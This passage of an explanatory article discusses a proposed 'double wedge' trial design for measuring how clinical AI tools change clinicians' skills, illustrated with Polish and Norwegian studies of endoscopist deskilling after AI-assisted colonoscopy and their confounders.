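The AI must not change during the trial, since an update can change the errors that clinicians have learned to expect. The design also covers only AI systems that give a single recommendation for a specific decision. Wang and Baiocchi exclude large language models, whose answers depend on what the user asks and can adapt to that user over time.

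One clinician's use of the AI must not affect another's decisions. That is hard to guarantee in a hospital, where colleagues discuss the software and compete for the same beds. Researchers could give everyone at a site the same schedule, but they would then need at least 2T sites instead of 2T clinicians.

Clinicians must also not change their behaviour in anticipation of a switch. An endoscopist who knows she will lose the AI in March might practise looking for polyps without it in February. Finally, if researchers measure patients' health rather than clinicians' accuracy, they must assume that the AI affects patients only through the clinician's decision. The embolism tool would break this assumption because it also moved suspicious scans to the front of the queue, and earlier treatment can help a patient even if the diagnosis is the same.

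Many trials assign assistance by patient, for example by whether the record number is odd or even. A double wedge would instead require hospitals to set up software that stores a schedule for each clinician and tracks her place in it. The design also measures habit only while the trial lasts, so a three-month trial could not show what happens after two years.

### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

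Wang and Baiocchi cite *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) as one reason to measure skilling. The study covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marked suspected polyps on the screen, but they switched it on only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI from about three months before its introduction with those from about three months after.

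They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, this rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) before AI was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The difference of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

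On days with AI, the rate was 25.3% (186 of 734). An ordinary comparison of days with and without AI would therefore show an apparent benefit of 2.9 percentage points. But if the endoscopists would have stayed at the earlier 28.4% had they never used the AI, the global effect is −3.1 points and the skilling effect is about −6. Both the apparent benefit and the negative global effect are small enough to be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in colonoscopy because their control groups included endoscopists who had become worse at working without it.

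That conclusion depends on whether the earlier figure is a fair substitute for a group that never used AI. Measuring the AI's effect on skill properly would have required endoscopists who had never used it and who worked during the same winter. The study had only its own endoscopists' results from the autumn, and several other things changed in between.

The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the heavier workload, rather than the AI, could explain the lower detection rate. The extra patients may also have had fewer adenomas. They were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, though more of them were men, which raises it. After adjustment for age, sex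 and whether patients had alarming symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The adjustment could not account for endoscopists' fatigue or unrecorded differences between patients. Sánchez mentions seasonal variation as another possible cause.

Part of the fall may also be regression to the mean. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop, 12.1 points, while the two centres that started at about 22% lost less. Even with AI, the rate was 25.3%, lower than before AI was introduced. Either the endoscopists lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, or something else made adenomas rarer or harder to find, with or without AI.

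If the decline was real, endoscopists may still have known how to find adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who become used to AI are less motivated and less focused without it. Endoscopists still found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy. These are more likely to become cancer, so any additional growths they missed may have been mostly less dangerous ones.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring skilling as defined, because the AI was removed after a period of use. In Norway, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the period with AI. The researchers recorded how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

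| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced group's increase with AI was statistically significant. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after the AI was removed than before it was introduced (95% confidence interval, 24% lower to 12% higher). This is consistent with a small loss of skill, but not with one as large as the 31% in Poland.

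The two studies may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, so their performance without it may have suffered only while they expected to have it back. The Norwegian researchers ignored polyps smaller than 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish endoscopists missed.

The Norwegian study shares a weakness with the Polish one, because every endoscopist went through the three phases in the same order. For the inexperienced group, the last phase came on average 17 months after the first, and ordinary practice over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. In a double wedge, some trainees would work without AI for those 17 months, and researchers could compare them with trainees who had just lost access to it.
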